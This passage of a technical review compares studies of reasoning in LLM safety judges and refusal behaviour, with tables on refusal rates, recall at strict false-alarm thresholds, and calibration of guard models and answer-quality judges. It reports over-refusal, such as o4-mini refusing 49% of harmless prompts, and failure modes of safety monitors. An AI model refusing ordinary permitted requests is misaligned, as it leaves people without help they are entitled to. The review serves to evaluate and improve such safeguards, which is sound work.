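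OpenAI acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat these models. It also warns that their reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they were asked to apply. A trace that cites a rule is therefore not proof that the rule exists. All the models in the multi-policy comparison reason, so the comparison doesn't show what reasoning contributes.

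OpenAI's report has no measure of confidence, and the results for DynaGuard are F1 scores. On the multi-policy test, more than half of the cases had at least one wrong label, and an operator would want to know whether the judge was less sure of those labels. Some tools do report confidence. *AdaGuard* (2026), which describes a newer judge for user-defined policies, mentions two systems, Jev and Laya, that let developers phrase a policy check as a question and get a probability back.

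### Reasoning and refusal in 18 models

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, the anonymous submission described earlier, makes a larger comparison. It was still under review at COLM, a conference on language modelling, in May 2026, so its findings are provisional. Its models decide whether to answer a request rather than judge someone else's text, and they have no written rule to apply. A model might also recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway, which would count as a miss even though it judged the request correctly.

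Each model received 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard safety test, and 100 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that merely sound dangerous, such as questions about medical procedures or historical violence. The whole procedure was run three times with largely different prompts. GPT-4o-mini decided whether each response was a refusal. The main score is Cal (harmful prompts refused minus harmless ones refused). Here are the five pairs, with the reasoning model first:

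| Pair | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Difference in Cal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / DeepSeek V3 | 85% / 78% | 14% / 24% | +0.17 (0.10 to 0.25) |
| QwQ / Qwen 2.5 | 78% / 75% | 4% / 3% | +0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) |
| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% / 90% | 49% / 7% | −0.36 (−0.43 to −0.30) |
| Qwen3 Thinking / Qwen3 Instruct | 89% / 95% | 46% / 31% | −0.22 (−0.30 to −0.14) |
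| Gemini 2.5 Flash / Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% / 97% | 39% / 32% | −0.13 (−0.20 to −0.06) |

The submission treats the QwQ and Gemini pairs as inconclusive. The Gemini interval excludes zero, but the difference is slightly smaller than the 0.14 that the test could reliably detect.

The effect of reasoning here varies between model pairs. R1 is better than its partner on both kinds of prompt, while Qwen3 Thinking is worse on both. The two Qwen3 versions disagreed on 140 of 600 prompts, and the version without reasoning was right in 103 of those cases. o4-mini refuses slightly more harmful prompts than GPT-4.1 Mini and seven times as many harmless ones. These two results could lie on the same ROC curve, in which case o4-mini would separate harmful from harmless prompts equally well but refuse at a much lower threshold. Qwen3's two results can't lie on one curve, sampling error aside, because the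 reasoning version has both lower recall and more false alarms.

Differences within a pair may also come from training. When the researchers prompted o4-mini to answer without reasoning, its Cal fell from 0.45 to 0.22, so o4-mini seems to benefit from its reasoning even though it does worse than GPT-4.1 Mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only other model that followed the instruction, and its Cal fell by only 0.02.

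The gaps also seem to depend on difficult prompts. In a small test that replaced the OR-Bench prompts with 25 harmless questions from real ChatGPT users, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini both scored a perfect 1. That sample is too small to rule out moderate differences.

### What the three kinds of trace are good at

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* also looks at how accuracy varies with the kind of reasoning. In deliberative traces, the model treats the decision as open, and in assessment-only traces, it treats the decision as obvious.

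| Trace type | Right on harmful prompts | Right on harmless prompts | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative | 81% | 81% | 0.62 |
| Assessment-only | 61% | 97% | 0.58 |
| Minimal | 59% | 89% | 0.48 |

The submission calls assessment-only traces a red flag because they miss 39% of harmful prompts. But their Cal, calculated here from the two accuracy figures, is almost as high as that of deliberative traces. Compared with brief assessment, deliberation mostly replaces misses with false alarms, and whether that's an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The difference remained on 297 prompts for which different models had produced both kinds of trace, so it isn't simply due to harder prompts leading to more deliberation.

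The type of trace and the decision together can also serve as a crude confidence signal. After a brief assessment, models were right 94.5% of the time when they refused but only 71.8% of the time when they answered. For deliberative traces, the figures were 79.4% and 82.0%. An operator could use this signal to decide which cases to review, though the percentages would change with the share of harmful prompts.

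It's less clear that deliberation causes the better balance. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) present evidence against the idea that reasoning gives a model room to reconsider an unsafe answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal state, and found that it could predict refusal from the first token of the trace. A model already likely to answer may write a shorter trace that contains fewer concerns.

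More deliberation does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Qwen3 Thinking deliberated in 85% of its traces and R1 in only 68%, yet R1 made far better decisions. The submission attributes this to R1's reinforcement learning, partly because a smaller model trained to imitate R1's traces refused only 65% of harmful prompts, against 85% for R1 in the same comparison. This result is relevant to GuardReasoner, which also learned from another model's traces. But R1 is about twenty times the size of the smaller model, so size may explain part of the difference.

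### Why another study found reasoning models safer

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models on five sets of harmful prompts and came to a more favourable conclusion about reasoning models. The three safest models were all reasoning models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. They measured safety by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe response, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

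The o4-mini pair shows how much this matters. By refusals of harmful prompts alone, o4-mini beats GPT-4.1 Mini by 96% to 90%. Once false alarms count equally, it loses by 0.47 to 0.83. The relative cost of the two errors decides the winner, as a weighted version of the score makes explicit:

$$\text{Cal}_w = w\,R_{\text{harm}} - (1-w)\,R_{\text{over}}$$

When $w=0.9$, refusals of harmful prompts count nine times as much as refusals of harmless ones, and the two models are practically tied at 0.81.

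*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* says that the Qwen3 and Gemini pairs reverse in the same way, but its figures contradict this. In both pairs, the model without reasoning refuses more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones, so it scores better on either metric. The choice of metric therefore explains only part of the disagreement.

Other differences between the studies matter too. Li and colleagues ranked models by their worst results under several kinds of attack and found that reasoning helped most against the strongest attacks. They also compared different model families, whose developers may have put different amounts of effort into safety. When they switched reasoning on and off within the same model and left out the extra attacks, reasoning often made the model less safe. On one test set, the average attack success rate for four models tested this way was 16.3% with reasoning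 and 9.3% without.

Even that result depends on what counts as unsafe. Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either the trace or the final answer contains harmful content. If only final answers are counted, the unsafe rate with reasoning drops to 10.8%, and the gap shrinks from 7 points to 1.5. The final answer is the more relevant measure for a judge whose trace stays hidden and whose operator uses only the verdict.

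### How much can verdicts tell an operator?

Verdicts on labelled cases are enough to measure misses and false alarms, and to estimate their consequences under a given policy. They also determine what a calibrated confidence score would have to average, since that average must equal the judge's accuracy. On equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, o4-mini made the right decision 73.5% of the time, so its confidence in those decisions would have to average 73.5%. If only 1% of prompts were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, both figures would be about 51%.

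But the verdicts don't show how confidence would vary across cases. o4-mini made about 53 errors per 200 prompts. If it were 55% confident in those decisions and at least 80% confident in the rest, a reviewer could find every error by checking the low-confidence decisions. Its Cal would be the same if it were 99% confident in every decision, but the reviewer could no longer use confidence to find the errors. GuardReasoner's F1 could likewise rise after reasoning while the remaining errors became harder to spot.

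Researchers often have some of the missing information already. Li and colleagues ran a safety classifier nine times to decide whether each response was unsafe and kept the majority verdict, so each case had a vote share. The submission on 18 models checked its refusal labels with three judges, whose F1 scores ranged from 74% to 88% against reference labels written mostly by another model. On the roughly 70% of cases where all three agreed, their shared verdict scored about 94%, so agreement was a useful sign of which verdicts to trust. However, the judges were told to give a one-word verdict, so the result doesn't show whether agreement would be as informative after reasoning.

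## Safety and faithfulness judges with reasoning switched on and off

Measuring how reasoning changes a judge's confidence requires two scores for every case from the same judge, one with a reasoning trace and one without. Chegini and colleagues did this for eleven judges in *Reasoning's Razor*, a study done at Apple. They conclude that reasoning usually makes a judge more accurate, but that it catches fewer violations when the operator can accept only a few false alarms. They attribute this loss to overconfidence, but their results are stronger evidence for the loss itself than for overconfidence as its cause.

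### The tasks and the judges

In the safety task, the judge decides whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply is safe. The nine test sets contain about 14,000 texts, 40% of which are labeled unsafe. In the faithfulness task (called hallucination detection in the paper), the judge checks an answer against a source document. The six test sets contain just under 15,000 answers, about half of them unfaithful. Only the faithfulness task has stated criteria, so its results are the better guide to rule compliance.

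Five of the judges are ordinary models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Three are reasoning models: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled DeepSeek-R1. The other three were trained as judges. Two of these, Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B, are existing faithfulness judges. The third is a safety judge that Chegini and colleagues made by training Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's training examples. Those examples all included reasoning traces, so this training did not teach the safety judge to give a verdict directly.

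The experimenters switched off the reasoning models' traces with empty thinking tags, and used token confidence as the score with reasoning both on and off. To check this score, they added the probabilities of the two labels for one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, on four test sets. The sum averaged more than 99% and was never below 95% on any set, so the score leaves out very little of the probability the model assigned to possible outputs.

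### Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate

Reasoning has the largest effect on the trained safety judge. With reasoning and the usual threshold of 0.5, the judge catches 76.9% of violations but also flags 15.3% of safe texts. If the operator raises the threshold until the judge flags only 1% of safe texts, it catches 13.8% of violations. Without reasoning, it catches 40.0% at the same false-alarm rate. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it catches 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without.

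The table gives the averages for all the judges, weighted by test set size. Each cell shows the direct result first, then the result after reasoning.

| Judge | Safety: accuracy | Safety: recall at 1% false alarms | Faithfulness: accuracy | Faithfulness: recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 54.5 / 65.8 | 21.7 / 3.6 | 58.0 / 55.4 | 3.0 / 2.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0 / 77.7 | 31.8 / 29.5 | 67.2 / 73.1 | 29.0 / 20.9 |
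| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6 / 78.9 | 33.5 / 21.7 | 75.7 / 79.1 | 46.1 / 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4 / 81.9 | 32.6 / 30.4 | 78.8 / 80.3 | 46.1 / 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5 / 81.8 | 36.1 / 24.1 | 81.7 / 83.8 | 51.0 / 32.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4 / 80.6 | 31.7 / 8.1 | 81.4 / 85.8 | 51.8 / 39.2 |
| K2-Think | 81.7 / 82.4 | 39.8 / 16.1 | 83.1 / 85.7 | 54.4 / 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 81.9 / 80.2 | 39.9 / 22.3 | 81.4 / 85.0 | 51.3 / 35.0 |
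| Llama-3-8B, trained for safety | 76.9 / 80.6 | 40.0 / 13.8 | n/a | n/a |
| Lynx-8B | n/a | n/a | 71.9 / 83.0 | 46.5 / 35.4 |
| Lynx-70B | n/a | n/a | 76.4 / 86.5 | 55.9 / 52.7 |

Recall at 1% is higher without reasoning in all 19 comparisons, by about 1 to 26 points. On faithfulness, reasoning makes nine of the ten judges more accurate, by up to 11 points. On safety, it makes two judges less accurate, Llama-3-8B and the distilled DeepSeek-R1, and adds 1.3 points or less for four others. Most of the safety judges therefore lose recall for little or no gain in accuracy, although the paper describes a trade-off between accuracy and recall at strict thresholds.

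Reasoning lowers AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank cases overall, for seven of the nine safety judges, but raises it for seven of the ten faithfulness judges. Faithfulness judges, which check answers against a source, therefore tend to rank cases better after reasoning, except among the very highest scores, where a 1% threshold falls.

The trained safety judge's 26-point gap in recall comes partly from its training. Before training, the same Llama model loses only 2.3 points of recall when it reasons. Training raised its recall without reasoning from 31.8% to 40.0% and cut its recall after reasoning from 29.5% to 13.8%. This may be because GuardReasoner's training traces contain little justified doubt. Training on traces doesn't always lower recall after reasoning. Lynx-8B starts from the same Llama model and has higher recall than that model both with and without reasoning.

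### CovidQA and the weight of one test set

On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, reasoning raises QwQ's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. Chegini and colleagues explain that QwQ's false-alarm rate after reasoning is only 2.4% at the usual threshold, so the threshold doesn't have to rise far to reach 1%. K2-Think and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 gain about as much as QwQ, and the two larger Qwen2.5 models gain 11 and 16 points. The other five judges, including both Lynx models, do worse when they reason.

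This exception matters more than the averages suggest, because they depend heavily on one test set, HaluEval. The published figures imply that HaluEval makes up about two-thirds of the faithfulness data, and reasoning lowers QwQ's recall on it from 66.2% to 45.9%. If all six sets counted equally, reasoning would lower QwQ's recall only from 29.7% to 28.8% and would raise the distilled DeepSeek-R1's from 30.0% to 30.2%. Weighting the sets equally is no more correct than weighting them by size, but operators can't assume that their own documents resemble HaluEval.

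The result also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. On faithfulness, QwQ's recall is level in the two modes at a 3% false-alarm rate, but at 5% it is higher with reasoning (69.1% against 65.6%). On safety, QwQ's recall at 5% is still far lower with reasoning (40.2% against 59.1%). The title of the October 2025 preprint says that reasoning "can hurt" recall, while the title of the version published at the EACL conference in March 2026 says that it "hurts". The preprint's wording fits the faithfulness results better.

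The Lynx-70B figures need some caution too. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, its AUROC and its recall at every threshold match Lynx-8B's to the last digit in both modes. This is probably a copying error, and it would change the average only slightly.

### Token confidence against stated confidence

The main experiments use token confidence. For QwQ, Chegini and colleagues also tested stated confidence on the safety task. These are the recall figures at a 1% false-alarm rate when the prompt asks for a stated confidence:

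| Confidence signal | Direct verdict | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning roughly halves recall when the operator uses token confidence and raises it by about half when the operator uses stated confidence. Chegini and colleagues recommend token confidence based on these results. Its advantage is large for direct verdicts but only 1.3 points after reasoning, when stated confidence does better on three of the nine test sets. On OpenAI's moderation set, stated confidence after reasoning catches 29.0% of violations, more than token confidence catches with or without reasoning.

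When stated confidence is the score, QwQ catches no violations at the 1% rate on four sets with reasoning and on five without it. The two signals mostly agree on which texts look worse, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 for direct verdicts and 0.81 after reasoning. But a model tends to use only a few different confidence values, so violations and safe texts can tie at the top, where no threshold separates them.

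Chegini and colleagues suggest that reasoning may improve the calibration of stated confidence. Higher recall can't establish that, because stated confidence could separate violations from safe texts better and still be too high.

### Following the score through the trace

The argument that reasoning causes overconfidence rests mainly on how the violation score changes within a trace. Besides the request for a YouTube script, whose score went from 9% to 99%, the paper shows two false alarms. In one, the text says that security reasons prevent the disclosure of Donald Trump's home address. The score starts near zero and reaches 99% after the trace wrongly states that the text reveals sensitive information. The trace later states that nobody intends harm, but the score stays at 96% or higher. In the other, the whole prompt is "Hey, I have a query". The trace describes it as too vague to assess,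 then states that a harmful request could follow, and the score ends at 99%.

Chegini and colleagues then took all the false alarms on each test set and averaged their scores at each point in the trace. They did this for Llama-3-8B on both tasks, and for Qwen2.5-7B and the trained Llama judge on safety only. The averages climb steadily and end close to certainty. They conclude that reasoning "systematically inflates confidence in errors".

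The curves include only cases that ended as false alarms, so all of them finished above 0.5. Any safe text that started below 0.5 had to rise to be included, and the curves leave out the safe texts that finished below 0.5. Suppose 100 safe texts all start at 0.30, and reasoning takes 30 of them to 0.98 and 70 of them to 0.01. The average over all 100 stays at about 0.30, while the average over the 30 false alarms rises from 0.30 to 0.98. Separate curves for all the safe texts and for the violations would show whether reasoning raises scores in general.

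The selection doesn't explain why the scores end so high, since a false alarm could end with a score of 0.6. The curves are good evidence that errors after reasoning come with very high scores, but poor evidence that reasoning turned doubtful cases into confident errors.

A diagram in the paper's appendix shows each case's direct verdict and its verdict after reasoning. The table below counts a false alarm as "new" if the direct verdict on that text was correct.

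| Judge and task | False alarms, direct | False alarms after reasoning | New false alarms | Violations caught, direct | Violations caught after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, safety | 1,095 | 453 | 63 | 3,854 | 2,901 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, safety | 1,762 | 954 | 52 | 4,433 | 3,979 |
| Llama-3-8B, faithfulness | 217 | 1,133 | 930 | 2,495 | 4,286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, faithfulness | 1,612 | 1,249 | 324 | 5,613 | 5,474 |

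On safety, reasoning changed Llama-3-8B's verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" 1,703 times and from "safe" to "unsafe" only 108 times, the opposite of what one would expect from the rising curves alone. Only 63 of its 453 false alarms after reasoning were texts it had judged safe when it answered directly, so the YouTube request is a fairly rare kind of error. The other 390 were already false alarms when it answered directly, and reasoning did not correct them.

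Llama-3-8B became less accurate on safety when it reasoned, because it raised 642 fewer false alarms but missed 953 more violations. The caption to these diagrams nevertheless uses this case as its example of how reasoning makes judges more accurate. On faithfulness, the same model flagged many more cases when it reasoned, raising 930 more false alarms but catching 1,791 more violations.

### Why lower recall doesn't prove overconfidence

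Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. If a judge became more confident, so that every 0.6 turned into 0.98 and every 0.4 into 0.02, the operator would set a higher threshold and catch the same violations. Overconfidence by itself therefore can't lower recall, and polarization can lower it only by making scores so extreme that they tie. Chegini and colleagues recorded scores fine enough to distinguish many degrees of near-certainty, so ties are unlikely to be the main problem with token confidence.

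Reasoning must have changed the ranking of the texts by placing more safe ones among the highest scores. This can happen even if reasoning rarely goes wrong. Suppose the judge reasons incorrectly about 2% of safe texts and gives each a score as high as a typical violation's. A threshold that allows 1% false alarms must exclude half of these texts, and it will also exclude about half of the violations. A direct judge might have given the same texts 0.3 or 0.4, well below the obvious violations.

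The paper reports neither calibration error nor a Brier score, so it doesn't show which mode is better calibrated. After reasoning, most of the trained safety judge's scores are below 0.1 or above 0.9, and 80.6% of its verdicts are right. As a rough estimate, if nine in ten scores lie in those ranges, its average confidence is at least 86%, which makes it overconfident by at least 5 points. The direct judge's scores are more moderate, but it is also less accurate, and we can't tell whether its calibration error is smaller without knowing its average confidence.

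### Small test sets, wrong labels and the wording of the prompt

On some test sets, the result depends on a few texts. The published percentages for AegisSafetyTest are consistent with 127 safe prompts, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows one false alarm. At that rate, the trained safety judge has a recall of 53.4% without reasoning and 22.4% with it. At 3%, which allows three false alarms, recall is 56.0% in both modes. At 5%, recall is higher with reasoning, at 73.7% compared with 61.6% without it. Allowing two more false alarms therefore removes a 31-point gap, and the recall figures are published without confidence intervals.

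Small samples can't explain the whole effect. ToxicChat has many more safe prompts, and the same judge catches 63.0% of violations there without reasoning and 27.3% with it. On XSTest, another safety set, the judge catches 78.2% of violations without reasoning at a 1% false-positive rate, and none with it. Allowing 5% false positives raises recall with reasoning to only 2.6%, so more than a few safe prompts must score above most of the violations.

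Wrong labels matter more at a strict threshold than for accuracy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 texts labelled safe are really violations. A judge that recognises every true violation, and scores them all about equally high, would appear to raise 20 false alarms. If only 10 are allowed, the threshold would have to exclude about half of all violations, so even a faultless judge would have a measured recall of roughly 50%. This is a realistic worry, since annotators found many label errors when they reviewed GuardReasoner's disagreements with its test sets. The direct judge is scored against the same labels, but it may lose less recall if it gives middling scores to mislabelled texts, many of which are probably borderline.

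The scores after reasoning are also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. With the prompt that asks for stated confidence, QwQ's token confidence after reasoning gave a recall of 16.8% on safety, about twice the 8.1% it gave under the plain prompt. Direct recall hardly changed. Chegini and colleagues also varied the capitalization of the labels with Qwen2.5-32B. On BeaverTails, a safety dataset, its recall after reasoning was 8.9% with "Safe" and "Unsafe", 19.7% with both labels in capitals and 18.0% with both in lower case. Direct recall was between 29% and 30.4% in all three versions. Direct verdicts had higher recall in every case, but the size of the gap depends partly on formatting.

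After these checks, the finding that reasoning lowers recall on safety at a 1% false-alarm rate looks well supported, at least for small and medium-sized open models. On faithfulness, reasoning lowers recall on HaluEval, but its effect elsewhere is uncertain. Errors after reasoning often come with extreme scores, but the evidence doesn't show that reasoning worsens a judge's calibration or that overconfidence causes the lost recall.

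### Averaging the two modes

Chegini and colleagues tried two main remedies. The simpler one averages each text's direct score and its score after reasoning. This works well on faithfulness, where QwQ's recall at 1% is 58.0% with the averaged score, compared with 51.8% for direct scoring and 39.2% after reasoning. Its accuracy of 86.0% is as good as with reasoning alone. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 reaches 55.9% recall, compared with 51.3% for direct scoring and 35.0% after reasoning. On CovidQA, QwQ catches 79.2% of violations with the averaged score and 70.6% with reasoning alone.

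The arithmetic suggests why. Let $d$ be the direct score and $r$ the score after reasoning:

$$s=\frac{d+r}{2}$$

When $r$ is close to 1, $s$ is close to $0.5+d/2$, so the direct score determines the order among the texts that the judge rates unsafe after reasoning. A text with a direct score of 0.9 then gets about 0.95, and one with a direct score of 0.3 gets about 0.65. The texts that score high in both modes rank highest, and a safe text that was flagged because of faulty reasoning moves down the ranking.

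Averaging helps safety judges less than it helps faithfulness judges. Compared with direct verdicts, it raises recall by at most 1.3 points for three of the five ordinary models and lowers it by 1.7 and 3.1 points for the other two, though it makes four of the five more accurate. Averaging isn't always the best choice for faithfulness either. On DROP, which requires arithmetic and counting over a passage, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 catches 14.6% of violations with reasoning and 8.0% with averaging.

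The operator still has to generate the reasoning trace, but the direct score adds only one short pass through the model. The method also requires token probabilities in both modes, which rules out many commercial reasoning models.

### Asking the judge to be certain

The other remedy adds an instruction to the prompt to answer "unsafe" only if the judge is at least a certain percentage sure. Chegini and colleagues tried levels between 60% and 99% with QwQ and K2-Think on four safety sets. Recall after reasoning rose on all four. On ToxicChat, requiring 90% certainty raised recall from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think, which had reached 49.4% with direct verdicts and no such instruction. Direct verdicts changed less under the instruction but remained better overall.

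The instruction must have improved the order of the scores, not just made the judge more reluctant to flag anything. A uniform reduction in the scores would leave recall at 1% unchanged, because the operator would lower the threshold to match. The order may have improved because the judge's reasoning now covers how strong the evidence is and stops at fewer far-fetched harms, but the paper doesn't analyse the traces to check this.

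Making the judge argue both sides helped much less. When Llama-3-8B was told to list reasons for each verdict before choosing, it caught 21.1% or 21.5% of violations on AegisSafetyTest, depending on which side it argued first. It caught 15.9% with ordinary reasoning and 44.0% when it gave its verdict directly. Chegini and colleagues infer that one-sided reasoning isn't the main cause of the loss. The test is too small to settle the question, because only one false alarm was allowed on that set.

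### Partial replications in 2026

Two papers by Na repeat parts of the experiment. For one of them, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), Na trained a Llama model with about 1.2 billion parameters on GuardReasoner's data, once with the reasoning traces and once with the labels alone. The average F1 over three runs was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without. This conflicts with the gains of 6 to 9 points that GuardReasoner reported for its smaller models, though Na's training was shorter and adjusted only a small part of the model.

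Na also measured recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. It was 10.1% for a reasoning judge and 44.8% for one that outputs a label directly, close to the 13.8% and 40.0% that Chegini and colleagues found. But Na's direct judge is a different kind of model, a 395-million-parameter encoder that reads the whole text at once and can't generate text. The comparison confirms that a reasoning judge can have very low recall at this false-alarm rate, but it doesn't show that reasoning is the cause.

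The same paper includes a result that seems to contradict the rising curves. Na trained a simple classifier on the reasoning judge's internal state at the verdict, then applied it to earlier points in the trace. The classifier's average confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the beginning and at the end, which Na takes as evidence that the judge decides before it reasons. An average can also stay flat because some scores rise while others fall, as in the example of the 100 safe texts. The classifier's average confidence also need not match the token confidence in the verdict. Both findings can be true because they are based on different signals and differently chosen cases.

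The later paper, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), covers judges that read images as well as text. Na reports that 99.8% of the scores from a reasoning judge, GuardReasoner-VL, were at zero or one. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this judge kept only about a tenth of its recall. The direct judge had a calibration error of 4.3%, which a standard correction reduced to 1.5%. Na does not report a calibration error for the reasoning judge, and the two judges are again built on different models.

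Na also had GuardReasoner-VL reason about the same cases several times. Two runs gave different verdicts on only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. The judge's F1 on text replies is about 79%, so it almost certainly gets far more than 2.5% of text cases wrong and must repeat most of those errors on every run. Lock-in on a favoured guess would cause this repetition, which would make vote share look nearly as certain as token confidence. However, wrong labels would also look like repeated errors, because a consistently correct judge would disagree with them on every run.

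### Judges with a written policy

The judges in Na's two papers have no explicit policy to apply. Na expects reasoning to be more useful when there is one, because a policy with several connected rules requires steps that a single pass may not be able to carry out. The results from Chegini and colleagues partly fit this expectation. Reasoning improved accuracy more on faithfulness, where the judge has stated criteria and a document to check, than on safety, where most judges gained little.

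*When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) tests models on decisions under company policies, with reasoning on and off. When the model had to give its decision as a single token, reasoning improved the result by 21.8 percentage points (interval 16.1 to 27.8). That is far more than DynaGuard gained from reasoning about written policies, but DynaGuard had already learned to apply such policies without reasoning. The improvement is in the decisions themselves, so an operator setting a strict threshold would also need to know how the model's confidence ranks the decisions it still gets wrong.

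## Experiments with judges of answer quality and correctness

Chegini and colleagues measured how well a judge's scores rank cases, both with and without reasoning, but not calibration. Wang and colleagues report squared error with and without reasoning, but their judges grade chatbot answers rather than enforce rules. In most such tests, the judge picks the better of two answers, so it doesn't need a fixed line between acceptable and unacceptable. It compares the answers on loosely defined qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The tests closest to judging rule compliance are safety comparisons with a written rubric, comparisons of answers to precise instructions, and yes-or-no checks of whether an answer is correct.

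### A short explanation narrows the scores

Wang and colleagues tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for evaluation. None is a reasoning model, so the only reasoning is the short explanation the prompt asks for. The two test sets, RewardBench and MT-Bench, consist of pairs of answers with human preferences. The judge either scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, scored both answers in one prompt, or named the better one. When the judge saw both answers together, the researchers ran it once in each order and combined the results.

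Reasoning narrowed the score distribution in every setting measured. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, or from about 0.8 to 0.3 of a point on the nine-point scale. When it compared answers to pick the better one, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002, so individual verdicts showed almost no uncertainty.

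Direct scoring, without reasoning, was more accurate in 30 of the 40 comparisons that used the mean score. It was more accurate in 24 of the 30 comparisons with the three small models and in six of the ten with GPT-4o, which also had one tie.

The advantage of omitting reasoning depends largely on using the whole score distribution. Without reasoning, Llama's most likely score was the same for both answers in 35% of RewardBench pairs, but the mean score was higher for the better answer in 69% of those ties. With reasoning, ties fell to 27% of pairs, and the mean was higher for the better answer in only 60% of them. Reasoning had removed some of the slight preferences that the mean can reflect. When RewardBench answers were scored separately, omitting reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean and only 1.4 points with the most likely score.

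Small models are less accurate at naming the better of two answers when they don't explain their reasoning first. Without the explanation, Prometheus-2's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The same model reached 81.6% when it scored each answer separately without reasoning, so the problem was the task format. Llama and Mistral also lost accuracy when they named the better answer without an explanation, though much less.

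### Squared error in both modes

The appendix gives the squared error of GPT-4o and Llama. In each cell below, the direct result comes first and the result after reasoning second.

| Judge and method | RewardBench: accuracy | RewardBench: squared error | MT-Bench: accuracy | MT-Bench: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, separate scores | 88.0 / 87.4 | 0.102 / 0.099 | 83.2 / 83.6 | 0.097 / 0.115 |
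| GPT-4o, naming the better answer | 90.5 / 88.6 | 0.077 / 0.094 | 85.9 / 87.3 | 0.101 / 0.136 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, separate scores | 79.3 / 72.7 | 0.155 / 0.198 | 81.5 / 78.7 | 0.104 / 0.129 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming the better answer | 68.6 / 74.2 | 0.214 / 0.187 | 76.5 / 80.0 | 0.135 / 0.126 |

For Llama, reasoning worsened both accuracy and squared error when the model scored answers separately, and improved both when it named the better answer. On MT-Bench, reasoning made GPT-4o slightly more accurate but clearly worsened its squared error, as one would expect if its confidence rose faster than its accuracy.

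Part of the increase may come from cases on which people disagree. Wang and colleagues computed MT-Bench accuracy on the 1,132 comparisons where the human judges were unanimous, but squared error on all 1,814, with the average human judgment as the target. If people are evenly split, a judge that is almost certain of either answer has a squared error of about 0.25, while a direct judge near 50% has almost none. When GPT-4o named the better answer or declared a tie, the correlation between the spread of its scores and the spread of human opinion was also higher without reasoning (0.27) than with it (0.19).

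The paper says that when GPT-4o compares answers directly, its squared error is "always minimized" without reasoning. This is true of the best setting on each test set, but not of every individual comparison. On RewardBench, with a five-point preference scale, the error was 0.106 without reasoning and 0.099 with it.

These figures are also not quite Brier scores of the token probabilities. The formula that combines the judge's scores into one prediction deliberately pulls hesitant judgments towards the middle:

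$$\text{prediction}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[X]}{\mathbb{E}|X|+\sigma(X)}$$

Here $X$ is the judge's preference, 1 for the first answer and −1 for the second, and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. If the judge gives the first answer a probability of 80%, then $\mathbb{E}[X]=0.6$ and $\sigma=0.8$, so the prediction is 0.33, or a probability of 67%. The correction matters more for direct verdicts, since $\sigma$ is close to zero when a judge is nearly certain. Someone who used the raw probabilities might therefore find a different gap between the modes.

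### Certain in both directions

Swapping the order of the two answers is another way to check a judge's confidence. On RewardBench, the swap changed GPT-4o's preference after reasoning by an average of 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mean squared change was 0.083. These averages can be this close only if nearly every change was close to 0 or 1. So in roughly 8% of pairs, GPT-4o was almost certain that one answer was better and, after the swap, almost certain that the other was.

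Without reasoning, the average change was almost the same (0.087), but the mean squared change was 0.037. The direct judge was just as sensitive to order, but its preferences moved by smaller amounts. One of the two verdicts in a reversed pair must be wrong. A high score from a single reasoned run doesn't reveal these errors, but running the judge in both orders does.

Intermediate steps don't always increase the effect of presentation order. When GPT-4o ranked several answers from best to worst, it was less sensitive to the order in which they were presented if it compared them in pairs first. However, the ranking was then less accurate, at 83.5% on MT-Bench compared with 85.9% when GPT-4o ranked the answers directly.

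Wang and colleagues used one prompt for each setting and one trace for each case, generated by always taking the most likely next token. Their results cover brief explanations by older models, and a model trained to reason at length could behave differently.

### Small reasoning models as judges

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They tested three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which can run with reasoning on or off. The judge named the better answer in each RewardBench pair, and every pair appeared in both orders. These are the accuracy figures for the largest model:

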